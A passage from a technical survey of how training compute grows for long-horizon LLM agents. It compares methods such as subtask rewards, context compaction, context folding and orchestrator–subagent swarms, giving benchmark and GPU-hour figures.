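The gains were 11.5 points on ScienceWorld and 9.8 points on FrozenLake. The longest task had the largest gain and the only saving in time, but the tasks differ in much more than length. DeepResearch and FrozenLake have almost the same number of turns, yet RLDS clearly helped only in FrozenLake. Terzolo and colleagues attribute the gains to how much performance varies between skills within a rollout. If an agent tends to do everything well or everything badly, dividing the reward adds little information.

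The scores compare RLDS and GRPO after equal numbers of updates, and the authors leave a comparison at equal compute to future work. On FrozenLake, the RLDS run took 10.3 hours on eight GPUs, or about 82 GPU-hours, while GRPO took 34 GPU-hours. With the same GPU-hours as RLDS, GRPO could have made more than twice as many updates, which might have closed some of the gap.

On ScienceWorld, RLDS used 233 GPU-hours and GRPO used 262, probably because RLDS generated fewer full rollouts. GRPO generated ten per task, while RLDS generated six and retried up to three from partway through. Based on the reported times, the six rollouts took about 140 seconds per update, compared with 221.5 for GRPO's ten. This saved about 80 seconds, but the retries and grading added about 56. GRPO with six rollouts would probably have been faster than RLDS, although it might also have learned less from each update.

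Still, the retries show how splitting can save more on longer tasks. An agent that restarts from step 30 of a 38-step rollout doesn't have to repeat the first 29. In ScienceWorld, generating the retries took only 22% as long as generating the original rollouts, compared with 76% in FrozenLake. The saving requires being able to restore the simulation to an earlier state, and it doesn't depend on how the program divides the reward. The table compares RLDS with plain GRPO, so the gains include the effects of both the retries and the divided reward.

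### Training a planner and an executor

BEACON and RLDS divide the reward, but the same policy still makes every decision in the same way. Hierarchical methods such as HiMAC and HiPER also divide the decisions between a planner that sets subgoals and an executor that carries them out.

In the web application, the planner might choose subtasks such as "build the tables" and "write the login code", and the executor takes about 50 steps for each. If the executor completes its subtasks well but the planner omits the password-reset emails, a single score for the whole task penalises every step. Separate credit can penalise the planner's choice without penalising the executor's good work. The planner also makes only four decisions in the project, so a bad one is much easier to find than it would be among 200 steps.

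*HiMAC* does not use a critic, a separate model that estimates the value of each situation. It argues that critics need many samples to learn from long text and rare rewards, and often become unstable. The planner's training depends on what the executor currently does, and vice versa. *HiMAC*'s joint training of the two addresses this problem, which also appears in the theorems of Drappo and colleagues.

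But testing the planner's decisions still takes many steps, because the executor has to carry out the whole plan. Each complete test of the four-part plan takes about 200 steps. The result also depends on the executor's skill, because errors compound across subgoals as they do across steps. If the executor completes each subgoal 90% of the time, even a perfect plan with twenty subgoals succeeds only 12% of the time.

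### How finely to divide a task

More subtasks provide more frequent rewards, but these help little if they don't correspond to progress. Wang and colleagues replaced BEACON's milestones with five random points in each rollout. Success on ALFWorld was 74.2%, compared with 72.8% for GRPO and 91.4% for BEACON with its real milestones.

They also removed half of the real milestones at random. Success fell to 82.8%, which erased almost half of the improvement over GRPO, and on WebShop about 40% of the improvement was lost. An incomplete set of milestones can therefore still help, which matters because someone has to design the detector for each environment. The researchers expect milestones placed too close together to make the advantages noisy, but they did not test denser ones.

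The way a program spreads credit within a segment also affects success rates. When every action in a completed segment received the same reward, success on ALFWorld fell to 71.8%, slightly worse than GRPO. Rewarding only the action that reached the milestone gave 81.2%. The agent may have learned to value wasted steps because they received the same reward as useful ones. On WebShop, however, equal rewards did slightly better than rewarding only the milestone action, at 64.1% against 62.1%.

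Terzolo and colleagues similarly needed several attempts to design a list of skills for each task. Broad categories such as "reasoning" and "tool use" worked poorly because the model tended to name the same deciding step for all of them. They recommend skills that match successive stages of the task, such as planning a search, reading the results and writing the answer. The list also has to be suited to the task in advance, but the stages of a long debugging job may only become clear as the agent works.

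BEACON's milestones also rely on the assumption that once the agent reaches one, its future success depends on the current state and hardly at all on how it got there. An agent holding an apple can heat it regardless of where it found the apple. The BEACON paper notes that the assumption is weaker when time or resources are limited, since the agent might use up too much of either before reaching a milestone. In software, code that works at one milestone can also make later changes difficult, and dividing a project into more subtasks creates more points at which this can happen.

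### What each experiment can measure

The table below covers the studies that vary task length or compare a divided reward with GRPO. BEACON's 2.4-fold reduction in rollouts is the closest to a measured saving in training compute, but it combines all task lengths, so it doesn't show how compute grows with task length.

| Study | Did task length vary? | Did the comparison match total compute? | Does it give a growth rate? |
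|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Yes, with the same decision rules | The controls apply to the tasks, not to compute | No; it shows instability on long tasks and recovery with shorter horizons |
| *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* | Yes, with 4, 8 and 16 steps | No; equal training steps covered different amounts of data | No |
| Park and colleagues | Yes in the lock, with 256 to 4,096 states; the robotics tasks varied the number of objects | No, but flat methods still fell short with larger models or longer training | No; performance fell faster for the one-step learner |
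| Wang and colleagues | Only between groups that also differ in task type | Nearly; both methods used the same number of rollouts and updates | No |
| Terzolo and colleagues | Only between four unrelated tasks | No; equal updates took 0.89 to 2.4 times as long | No |

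## Training one agent across several fresh contexts

With context compaction, an agent replaces its history with a summary, so it can train on a long task without holding all of it in one context. Experiments on such agents come closest to isolating the effect of fresh contexts, because they make little or no use of separately trained parts or subtask rewards.

Fresh contexts of a fixed size slow the growth of compute per rollout, c(T). Their effect on the number of rollouts, N(T), is harder to predict. A shorter context can make each step more reliable, but each summary may leave out something the agent needs later.

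### Reasoning in short rounds

Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Cache*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to solve competition maths problems in rounds. Each round has three steps:

1. The model reads the problem and the latest summary, if there is one, and reasons for up to 16,000 tokens.
2. It writes a new summary of a paragraph or two, based on this reasoning and the old summary.
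3. The program discards the reasoning and starts the next round with only the problem and the new summary.

Twelve rounds give the model 192,000 tokens of reasoning, although no single context is much longer than 16,000.

During training, the model runs only three rounds in a row for each problem, producing three summaries. The training program picks two of them, and the model writes eight new solutions from each. The program scores every solution by its final answer and compares the eight that started from the same summary with one another, as in GRPO.

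In the second stage, the program also stores the summaries. On later passes through the data, the model starts from a stored summary instead of from the problem alone, so each pass can go three rounds further. After four passes, the model could be practising on summaries from the twelfth round.

This resembles the idea in the discussion of *h1* that an agent starting from a correct state after step 49 can practise step 50 alone. A stored summary provides a similar starting point with little compute, though it may contain mistakes. Restoring it in a maths problem only means pasting in text, but in the web application the program would also have to restore the half-built code and database.

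An appendix compares the attention compute of this method with that of standard training on long rollouts. One unit here is the attention compute for a 16,000-token round, and n is the number of such rounds in the target length. For each problem in an update, the two methods need:

standard training: 8 × n²

Reasoning Cache: 3 + (2 × 8) = 19

The table shows the compute used by standard training divided by that used by Reasoning Cache. The appendix's figures cover only attention, which exaggerates the saving, so the last row gives the ratio of tokens the model writes. The ratio for total compute should lie between the attention and token ratios.

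| Target length in tokens | 16,000 | 32,000 | 192,000 | 512,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio in attention compute | 0.4 | 1.7 | 61 | 431 |
| Ratio in tokens written | 0.4 | 0.8 | 5 | 13 |

By this calculation, the compute needed for a Reasoning Cache update does not depend on the target length. But the calculation assumes that a model trained in 16,000-token rounds will perform as well at 512,000 tokens as one trained at that length.

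### Cheaper learning or good extrapolation?

On the November 2025 round of HMMT, a student maths competition, accuracy rose from 40% with 16,000 tokens to nearly 70% with about 500,000. Much of this gain doesn't come from training. The next table shows the results for up to 192,000 tokens.

| Model | Reasoning at test time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One context, 16,000 tokens | 39.8% |
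| Original | Twelve rounds | 56.7% |
| Standard reinforcement learning | One context, 32,000 tokens | 48.3% |
| Standard reinforcement learning | Twelve rounds | 60.2% |
| Reasoning Cache training | Twelve rounds | 66.3% |

Working in rounds raised the original model's accuracy by 17 points without any training. Reasoning Cache training added almost 10 more points. Standard training would have provided about a third of that additional gain, since the model trained that way also improved when it worked in rounds.

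The standard run used rollouts of up to 32,000 tokens and the same number of updates. According to the compute table, it used between 0.8 and 1.7 times as much compute as Reasoning Cache. A six-point advantage at roughly equal compute is evidence of more compute-efficient learning, at least for this model and this kind of problem. The much larger compute reductions in the table are hypothetical. Wu and colleagues could not reliably train beyond 32,000 tokens in one context, so they had no model trained at 192,000 or 512,000 tokens to compare with.

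Training from late starting points also raised accuracy, so extrapolation does not explain everything. The gain was largest for long reasoning, even though each practice attempt was short. On AIME 2025, another maths competition, this second stage of training raised accuracy at 192,000 tokens by 9.4 points with stored summaries and by about 4 points without them. At 16,000 tokens, the gain with stored summaries was only 2.7 points.

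The method can score every round separately because, on maths problems, the model can nearly always reach some final answer within 16,000 tokens. Many agent tasks don't allow this. For example, an agent that stops after 50 of the web application's 200 steps has no finished application to test. A developer would have to either write a separate test for that stage, which is a subtask reward, or let the agent finish.

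Scoring each round by its own answer also discourages exploration that would help only in a later round. Wu and colleagues expect the method to do poorly on problems that require searching through many possibilities, because the summary would have to list everything the model has tried. That summary would get longer as the task does, so compute would again grow quadratically.

### Training summaries under a whole-task reward

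In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents that are rewarded only at the end of the task. Their larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, has a context of 80,000 tokens. When fewer than about 10,000 tokens remain, the agent writes a summary and continues in a new context with its instructions, the summary, and the two most recent turns in full. It can do this up to three times, so an attempt can use up to four contexts.

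Every segment of the attempt, including the summaries, receives the same final reward, so the agent learns to write summaries that help it finish. This required two changes to the training calculation.

One concerns distance from the reward. Each segment is a separate training example, and a simple program would place the final reward at the end of every one. An action in the first segment would then look as if it came shortly before success, even if three more segments of work followed. The method therefore shrinks the credit for earlier segments:

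corrected credit = credit within the segment × dⁿ

Here n is the number of tokens the model wrote in later segments, and d is slightly less than 1. If d were 0.9999, a segment followed by 10,000 such tokens would keep 37% of its credit. Without this correction, the success rate on SWE-bench Verified fell from 66.4% to 63.0%.

The other change weights every token equally. If segments were weighted equally instead, a short summary would count as much as a long stretch of coding. Without this change, the success rate was 60.0%, almost the same as before training.

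The results below are for GLM-4.5-Air, with summaries allowed during the test. Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a set of command-line tasks for agents.

| Training | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 59.8% | 21.3% |
| One context of 80,000 tokens | 62.5% | 23.6% |
| One context of 160,000 tokens | 62.8% | 23.2% |
| Several contexts, summaries not trained | 64.5% | 21.7% |
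| CompactionRL | 66.4% | 26.2% |

The model trained with a 160,000-token context did better on SWE-bench Verified, scoring 64.0%, when it was also tested in one long context. CompactionRL scored 2.4 points higher than that, a difference of about five of the 200 tasks in the sample. Training across fresh contexts therefore seems to have worked at least as well as training in one context twice as long.

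Li and colleagues give success rates but no GPU-hours for the 160,000-token run, so we can't tell whether CompactionRL took less compute than that run. The published comparison of training resources covers CompactionRL and SUPO, an earlier method that also trains agents with summaries. CompactionRL used 1,472 GPU-hours and SUPO 1,600, for about 11,000 rollouts each. Because both use fresh contexts, the 8% difference doesn't measure how much compute fresh contexts save.

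The saving was probably modest. In a related test with a smaller model and 64,000-token contexts, the agent wrote about one summary per task, so a typical attempt filled one context and part of another. If an attempt fills exactly two contexts, starting the second one fresh halves the attention compute and leaves the rest unchanged.

The developers of GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, used CompactionRL in its training. That suggests the method is practical at large scale, where longer contexts would also use more GPU memory.

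### How much depends on the summary

In that related test, Li and colleagues kept the same agent, GLM-4.7-Flash, and changed only the model that wrote its summaries. On SWE-bench Verified, the agent solved 49.0% of tasks with the weakest summariser, 50.5% with its own summaries and 55.5% with the strongest summariser. The 6.5-point difference between the weakest and strongest is large, given that there was about one summary per task. CompactionRL training brought the same agent to 56.0%, so using a better summariser helped almost as much as training.

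Poor summaries had a few typical errors. Some recorded that a test had failed but gave the wrong reason. Others described a temporary debugging change as the final solution, or listed the task as complete when the code still violated a requirement. In one example, a database error occurred early in the task and a later test passed, but the summary listed the error as current, and the agent spent the rest of the attempt trying to fix it.

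Mistakes like this also affect what the agent learns. If a misleading summary causes a failure, the whole-task reward also counts against good actions before and after it. The risk grows with the number of summaries. Suppose each summary has a 95% chance of keeping everything essential, and the agent can't recover what it loses. Nothing essential will be lost in 86% of attempts with three summaries, but in only 21% of attempts with thirty. N(T) would then contain a new factor that grows exponentially with the number of contexts. Real coding agents can often recover by rereading files, so the effect should be smaller for them.

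Longer segments would reduce the number of summaries but increase attention compute. When Wu and colleagues instead shortened each round from 16,000 tokens to 4,000, nearly half of the rounds ended before the model reached an answer, and accuracy fell because there was too little progress to summarise. Accuracy was highest with summaries of at least two paragraphs. It was lower when summaries were too brief or when the model received its entire previous reasoning instead.

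The two teams got different results from training the summaries themselves. In CompactionRL, this training improved scores for both models on both benchmarks. Wu and colleagues rewarded each summary by the share of correct solutions that followed from it, and a model trained only in this way was no better than the original. They think this is because even an accurate summary gets no reward if the problem is too hard to solve in the next round. The tasks may also matter, because a maths model can derive a lost result again, while a coding agent with a wrong account of the code may not realise that anything is missing.

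Trained summaries also got longer over the course of CompactionRL training, which affects the growth rate only if longer tasks need longer summaries.

### Opening and closing branches

CompactionRL writes a summary whenever the context fills up, which can be in the middle of a subtask. *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) lets the agent choose where a subtask begins and ends. The agent can open a branch with instructions for a subtask, work there, and close it with a message about the outcome. The program then removes the branch's intermediate steps and adds only the message to the main thread.

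In the web application, the agent could open a branch for the login code, spend 50 steps on it, and return with a note on which files it changed. While working in the branch, the agent can still see the main thread, which a separately run subagent usually cannot. The agent can have only one branch open at a time and cannot open a branch within a branch.

The training is end to end, so the outcome of the whole task determines the reward for every part of the attempt. When trained with this reward alone, the agent left too much work in the main thread and completed fewer tasks within the limit than before training. The full method, FoldGRPO, adds penalties for filling more than half of the main context, for straying from a branch's subtask, and for failed tool calls. These penalties control how the agent divides its work but don't reward it for completing a subtask correctly.

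The team trained a 36-billion-parameter model with a 32,000-token context and up to ten branches, and compared it with the same model in a single 327,000-token context. BrowseComp-Plus consists of questions that take many searches to answer.

| Training | BrowseComp-Plus | Tool calls | SWE-bench Verified | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One long context, GRPO | 54.0% | 10.2 | 57.4% | 55.4 |
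| Branches, GRPO | 56.7% | 16.0 | 56.4% | 79.5 |
| Branches, FoldGRPO | 62.0% | 19.2 | 58.0% | 96.5 |

The first two rows use the same training algorithm, so comparing them nearly isolates the effect of the context. Their success rates are similar, with a small gain on one benchmark and a small loss on the other. According to the conference abstract, *Scaling Long-Horizon Agent via Context Folding*, the agent likewise matches the baselines with a context up to ten times smaller.

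The agent worked in a context ten times smaller but also did more, so its compute did not necessarily fall tenfold. With FoldGRPO, it made 1.7 times as many tool calls as the long-context agent on SWE-bench Verified and 1.9 times as many on BrowseComp-Plus. On hard questions, its responses grew from about 100,000 tokens to more than 160,000 during training. Sun and colleagues found that the long-context model still took more time per training step, but they measured rollout time only for the main thread.

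Branches also don't fully remove quadratic growth. After training, the main thread contained about 8,000 of more than 100,000 total tokens. If it stays at 8% of the total as tasks get longer, and each branch stays the same size, every token in a branch still attends to a main thread whose average length is 4% of the task. For very long tasks of T total tokens, attention compute then approaches 0.04 × T², about a twelfth of the 0.5 × T² needed in a single context. The main thread would also fill its 32,000-token context after about 400,000 tokens of work. The team suggests compressing closed branches further, which might solve both problems.

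The agent handled more branches than it had trained with. When the researchers combined 50 easy questions into one task, the agent opened an average of 32.6 branches, and its advantage over the single-context agent grew with the number of questions. But the questions were unrelated, so the task resembles METR's example of 1,000 separate maths problems more than a long debugging job.

### Costs that come back

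When an agent has a single growing history, the training program can process a finished rollout in one pass. The context for each action is all the text before it, so the program can reuse its calculations for earlier tokens. Replacing the history with a summary changes the beginning of the text, so everything after the summary needs a separate pass.

With one or two summaries per rollout, this adds little, because each pass is also shorter. It matters more when the context changes often. Shao, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *FoldAct*, trained a search agent that could write a summary at any turn, so the number of passes could approach the number of turns. They reduced the cost by training on a random half of the turns. With 16 GPUs and a 7-billion-parameter model, the times were:

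| Training | Seconds per step |
|---|---|
| Full history processed again at every turn | about 4,847 |
| Summaries, half of the turns, with a consistency check | about 934 |
| Summaries, half of the turns, without the check | about 98 |

The first row is a poor baseline for flat training because flat training would need to process the history only once. Fresh contexts look up to 50 times faster when compared with that row, but few developers would choose the method it describes.

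Without the consistency check, the agent began to write long, repetitive text after about 50 steps, and training collapsed at step 173. Shao and colleagues attribute this to a feedback loop in which each update changes the summaries, the summaries change what the agent sees, and poor summaries lead to worse updates.

The check counters this by comparing the model's predictions from the summary with those from the full history and training the model to make them similar. With the check, training stayed stable, but the program had to process the full history again, which took about 90% of the time per step. So although the agent's own contexts stayed short, the update again included computation that grows with the length of the whole task.

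Other teams have trained agents with summaries but without such a check. CompactionRL trained its smaller model for 180 steps, and Context Folding trained its model for 50. The check may therefore be necessary only in FoldAct's set-up. FoldAct's agent could change its context much more often, which gives the feedback loop more chances to develop.

Fresh contexts can also make rollouts longer, since an agent that no longer runs out of space can keep working. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2026) observed this in *ECHO* when they trained a 32-billion-parameter model on BrowseComp-Plus with SUPO's rolling summaries. During training, the agent took more turns and wrote longer responses, until tool calls used more resources than anything else. By the end, it averaged 62.5 turns per attempt.

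Some of those turns were useful, since the agent answered 36.1% of the test questions correctly, compared with 28.9% for GRPO in a single 32,000-token context. Others were redundant searches that happened to precede a correct answer. A whole-task reward reinforces both, and once a summary has merged the history, the training program can't trace the decisive fact to the search that supplied it.

ECHO keeps that link. After every tool call, the agent writes a one-sentence note, and the program stores it with the turn number. When the context is full, the agent selects up to eight earlier notes to keep, along with the three latest turns. If the attempt does better than its group's average, training gives credit only to the final segment, the selections, the selected notes, and the turns those notes came from.

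The resulting agent averaged 45.3 turns and answered 43.4% of the questions correctly. Its lead over SUPO was only six questions on a test set of 83. The 28% reduction in turns is a constant-factor saving at this task length. With another model, SUPO's turns also multiplied, but its accuracy fell to 13.3%, below GRPO's 22.9%, while ECHO reached about 35%. Longer rollouts can therefore increase training compute without improving the agent.

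In ECHO, the agent reads the list of notes from all earlier turns each time the context fills up. Doubling the number of turns doubles the length of this list and roughly doubles how often the agent reads it, so the total amount of notes read still grows quadratically, though from a very low level.

### When one attempt takes twelve hours

Splitting the history works differently when the model only has to imitate recorded attempts. In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a 106-billion-parameter model to reproduce research papers, which requires reading a paper, writing the code and running the experiments. They collected thousands of long attempts by Claude 4.5 Sonnet and cut them into overlapping pieces that fit the model's context. Each piece began with the task description and the part of the attempt where Claude read the paper.

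Training on these pieces raised the model's score on PaperBench, a test of this skill, from 38.6 to 55.9, and the average number of turns per attempt from 115 to 733. The model learned to keep working for hundreds of turns even though no training example contained a whole attempt.

A model can learn by imitation from separate pieces of a recorded attempt because the recording already includes the right next action at every point. The program can take any piece and train the model to predict its actions, without running an experiment or waiting for a final score. Imitation then takes compute that grows linearly with the length of the recordings, plus the compute needed to reread the opening material in every piece.

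In reinforcement learning, the agent has to produce the attempts itself. A complete attempt at reproducing a paper can take more than 12 hours, and splitting the text into pieces afterwards does not reduce that time. Liu and colleagues considered training on complete attempts infeasible, so they stopped each attempt at a time limit and raised the limit in stages. A two-hour limit cuts an attempt that would take 12 hours or more to at most a sixth of its length. This curriculum over length added another 6.7 points to the PaperBench score.

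A curriculum like this needs a way to score unfinished work. PaperBench gives partial credit by grading the code against a detailed list of requirements. With a pass/fail test of the whole project, most attempts that stopped after two hours would have scored zero.

The limits also caused idle time. Most attempts started and reached the limit together, so the machines that ran the agents sat unused while the grading model worked through a long queue. The team had those machines start the next attempts during grading and carry unfinished ones over into the next round.

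### What still grows with the whole task

Fresh contexts reduce peak GPU memory use as well as attention compute. If the segments and summaries keep a fixed size, peak memory use no longer rises with task length. The other work in a rollout, such as writing actions and running tools, still grows at least in proportion to task length. In the Context Folding and SUPO experiments, this work grew further during training because the agents took more steps.

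The larger difference between the methods is how much of the task an agent must complete before it gets a score.

| Method | What the agent must complete before a score |
|---|---|
| Reasoning Cache | One round of reasoning, from a stored or newly written summary |
| KLong | As much as it can within the current time limit |
| CompactionRL, Context Folding, FoldAct and ECHO | The whole task |

For the methods in the last row, the number of rollouts, N(T), can still rise steeply with task length unless fresh contexts make each step more reliable. None of these experiments measured N(T) at several task lengths.

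Reasoning Cache and KLong avoid some full-length attempts because they can score incomplete work. A developer could do the same in a single long context by stopping attempts early, if the incomplete work could be graded. The number of full-length attempts therefore seems to depend more on whether incomplete work can be scored than on whether the context is fresh.

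## The cost of orchestration in large multi-agent systems

An agent that compacts its context still works through a task one step at a time. An orchestrator can instead assign subtasks to many subagents that work simultaneously, each in a fresh context. This finishes the task sooner, but the compute it uses depends on the total work done by all the agents, including dividing the task and combining the results.

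The main example is Kimi K2.5, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026. Moonshot trained it specifically to direct subagents, and its "Agent Swarm" mode can run up to 100 of them on one task.

### Training only the orchestrator

The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the model's technical report, describes the training method, parallel-agent reinforcement learning. Each attempt at a task has four steps:

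1. The orchestrator reads the task, creates subagents and writes instructions for each one.
2. The subagents work in parallel, using tools such as web search and a browser.
3. Each subagent returns a single message. The orchestrator then assigns more work or finishes the task.
4. The training program scores the attempt and updates only the orchestrator.

The subagents run on frozen earlier versions of the model. The training program treats their reports as outside information, like search results. None of the subagents' text enters the update, unlike the segments in CompactionRL, the method used for GLM-5.2.

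The Kimi Team gives two reasons for freezing the subagents. Credit assignment is hard because a reward for the whole task provides little information about which subagents did good work. Training the subagents too would be less stable, because the orchestrator would have to learn to manage subagents whose behaviour kept changing.

The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

reward = task success + λ₁ × parallel work + λ₂ × share of subtasks finished

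The reward term for parallel work counters a failure that the team calls serial collapse, in which the orchestrator does everything itself. An orchestrator that delegates badly at first may score higher by working alone, and then it never learns to delegate. But if creating subagents is rewarded, the orchestrator can launch many of them with pointless subtasks. The term for finished subtasks discourages this. Both weights, λ₁ and λ₂, fall to zero during training, so by the end only success on the whole task is rewarded.

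### What one training attempt costs

The training program can't score the whole task until the subagents have done their work. Each attempt at a 1,500-call task therefore takes about 1,500 tool calls, even if the orchestrator makes only 15 decisions. Doubling the total work roughly doubles the compute per attempt.

Not counting attention, freezing the subagents reduces the compute for each attempt by at most a factor of four, however long the task is. If the subagents account for 95% of the tokens, leaving them out of the update reduces the average compute per token from 8 FLOPs per parameter (2 to process the token and 6 to learn from it) to 2.3.

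The Kimi Team also saved compute by first training the orchestrator with small subagents and later switching to larger ones. The technical report doesn't give the subagents' sizes or the length of each stage. If the small subagents took a tenth of the compute per token, an attempt in the example above would take about a quarter as much compute. This saving is another constant factor, and it applies only to the early stage.

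This method could change the growth rate through the number of attempts, N(T). Like the planner in HiMAC, the orchestrator makes few decisions, which makes credit assignment easier. However, the subagents learned their skills in earlier training, and a full account has to include that compute. The theorems that assume fully trained options also leave out the compute used to train them. The developer can train the subagents once if longer tasks only contain more subtasks of a familiar kind, but has to train them again if longer tasks need new skills.

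Frozen subagents also can't learn from problems that appear only in their combined work. If a subagent leaves the password-reset column out of the web application's database, the orchestrator can learn to write better instructions or order a check, but the subagent itself will make the same mistake next time.

### Critical steps

The Kimi Team limits training attempts by critical steps, which count the longest chain of work that has to happen in sequence. An attempt consists of stages. In each stage, the orchestrator acts, and it may launch a group of subagents:

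critical steps = sum over stages of (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest subagent)

Suppose a single agent takes 200 steps to look up facts about 40 companies. Now suppose an orchestrator divides the list among five subagents instead. They repeat a few searches, so they take 40, 42, 44, 45 and 47 steps, 218 altogether. The orchestrator takes three more to assign the work, check the reports and write the final table. The total is 221 steps, but only 50 of them are critical (the orchestrator's 3 plus the 47 taken by the longest-running subagent).

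Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens to an agent's context, and the orchestrator writes 2,000 tokens of instructions for each subagent and reads a 1,000-token report from it. The last row of the table uses the earlier formulas for Qwen2.5-32B and covers one rollout, excluding the update.

| | One agent, one context | Orchestrator and five subagents |
|---|---|---|
| Critical steps | 200 | 50 |
| Total steps | 200 | 221 |
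| Tokens | 200,000 | 251,000 |
| Quadrillions of FLOPs | 40 | 25 |

If every step takes equally long, elapsed time falls by a factor of four while the number of tokens rises by a quarter. FLOPs fall by a factor of 1.6, but only because of the fresh contexts. A single agent that compacted its context four times would need even fewer FLOPs, about 20 quadrillion, but would be no faster.

If the list had 80 companies and the orchestrator launched ten subagents, there would still be about 50 critical steps, but total steps and tokens would double. Critical steps can therefore stay constant while compute grows in proportion to task length. The limit on critical steps also does little to discourage wasted work, because an extra subagent that finishes before the slowest one adds no critical steps.

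### The speed-up and the accuracy gain

Moonshot AI's announcement, *Kimi K2.5*, describes critical steps as a metric aimed at latency. It reports that the swarm needed 3 to 4.5 times fewer critical steps than a single agent to reach a given score on WideSearch, a test of gathering many facts from the web. Elapsed time fell by a factor of up to 4.5.

The swarm's advantage increased with the target score. When the target rose from 30% to 70%, the single agent's time rose from about 1.8 units to over 7, and the swarm's from about 0.6 to 1.6. The technical report calls the swarm's time nearly constant, but it grew about 2.7-fold by these figures, compared with 3.9-fold for the single agent. The figures also show how time grows with the target score, which is not the same as task length.

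Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, a product guide, describes the version for Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026. The maximum number of subagents rose from 100 to 300, and the maximum number of tool calls per task rose from 1,500 to more than 4,000. Both sets of limits work out to about 13 to 15 calls per subagent, so the system seems to have grown by adding subtasks rather than lengthening them. The stated speed-up is again 4.5 times.

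These speed-ups are all reductions in latency, the time a user waits for the result, not in training compute. The closest thing to a published cost is the guide's note that a swarm task uses several times the credits of a regular agent task. Credits are a price, and users may choose the swarm for larger tasks, so this doesn't show how the compute compares for the same work.

The swarm also improved accuracy, but fresh contexts may explain much of the gain. On BrowseComp, a set of questions about facts that are hard to find online, the swarm scored 78.4%, compared with 60.6% for a single agent that failed whenever its context filled up. A single agent that discarded its history and continued scored 74.9%, 3.5 points below the swarm. According to Moonshot AI, the swarm also needed about 40% fewer critical steps than a baseline that manages its context, a smaller speed-up than on WideSearch.

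### What context management costs at inference

Researchers have measured compute use in more detail for inference, when people run finished models, than for training. These measurements are relevant to training because generating a rollout also involves running the model. But they leave out the compute used to update the model and don't show how many rollouts a model needs to learn a task.

*ReFold* (Su, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of shortening a single agent's context on the same 50 software bugs. With a budget of 16,000 tokens, an agent that summarised its history made a median of four extra model calls per task. These calls added about 152 seconds and accounted for 14% of the cost. If longer tasks need proportionally more summaries of the same size, summarising should remain a roughly constant share of the cost.

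Another method replaced old tool results with placeholders. It needed no extra model calls, but it kept changing earlier text, so the share of text that the model could reuse from the cache fell from 84% to 23%. The lost caching made up 31% of the cost per task. Subagents avoid this problem if they only add to their own contexts, but they have to process their instructions from scratch.

In further tests, the agent summarised its history when it had used 75% of its context:

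| Context limit in tokens | Summaries per task | Tokens processed per task | Cost per task | Median time | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256,000 | 0 | 965,000 | 19.5 cents | 9.8 minutes | 38 |
| 32,000 | 1.0 | 664,000 | 15.3 cents | 10.7 minutes | 37 |
| 16,000 | 5.0 | 450,000 | 13.5 cents | 11.6 minutes | 38 |

The smallest context reduced tokens by 53% but cost by only 31%, because many of the tokens it avoided were cheap cached ones. A study that counts only tokens would overstate the saving. The smallest context also took 18% longer. Su and colleagues' own method, ReFold, removes repeated and finished material without extra model calls and changes the earlier text only once every three steps. It kept the share of cached text at 87%, but on a harder set of bugs it reduced tokens by 18% and cost by only 2%.

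### When a model calls itself

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) lets a model divide its input by writing code. A program stores the long text as a variable, so the text doesn't fill the model's context. The model writes code that searches the text, cuts it into pieces and calls a language model on any number of them. In the tests below, GPT-5 wrote the code and the cheaper GPT-5-mini processed the pieces.

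| Task | Input tokens | GPT-5 alone | With sub-calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about code | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 24.0%, $0.13 | 62.0%, $0.11 |
| OOLONG: combining nearly every entry | 131,000 | 44.0%, $0.14 | 56.0%, $0.43 |
| OOLONG-Pairs: combining pairs of entries | 32,000 | 0.1%, $0.16 | 58.0%, $0.33 |

Sub-calls saved money when the model could ignore most of the input. On questions about a collection of 6 to 11 million tokens, the system cost $0.99 on average, while having GPT-5-mini read everything would have cost an estimated $1.50 to $2.75. When almost every entry mattered, sub-calls tripled the cost, though they also improved the score. With Qwen3-Coder, an open model, the cost on OOLONG rose tenfold, from $0.06 to $0.61, and the score rose by 12 points.

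Costs also varied widely between runs. The median run cost less than the median run of the model alone, but the average was higher because a few runs made many calls when the model had trouble finding an answer. In reinforcement learning, the developer pays for every rollout, including the expensive ones, so the average matters more than the median. Zhang and colleagues warn that the cost of sub-calls can rise sharply, and they leave safeguards to future work.

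They also report that a 4-billion-parameter model learned to use this system through reinforcement learning on inputs of 64,000 tokens, and that its skill carried over to harder versions of the task with a million tokens. If this held generally, a developer could avoid training on the longest inputs. But the task was to find and reproduce repeated passages in a long text, and a program can divide that work without losing anything important.

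### One agent or several on the same budget

Multi-agent systems often do better than single agents partly because they use more compute. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared single-agent and multi-agent systems given the same number of thinking tokens. The single agents did as well or better on questions that require combining several facts.

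Their explanation uses the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. A message that an agent writes about a text can't contain more information about the answer than the text does. A single agent that uses its context perfectly therefore has an advantage over agents that exchange messages. Real models use long contexts imperfectly, and Tran and Kiela expect multiple agents to become competitive when this problem is severe enough. The results for recursive language models fit this prediction, although those systems didn't have equal budgets.

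*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four multi-agent designs in 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark. All systems had the same tools and prompts, and matched computing budgets. The table shows average success rates on four of the six benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best multi-agent design | Worst multi-agent design |
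|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent: financial research | 34.9% | 63.1% | about 55% |
| BrowseComp-Plus: web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | about 21% |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing bugs | 52.2% | 51.1% | 44.4% |
| PlanCraft: crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | 17.0% |

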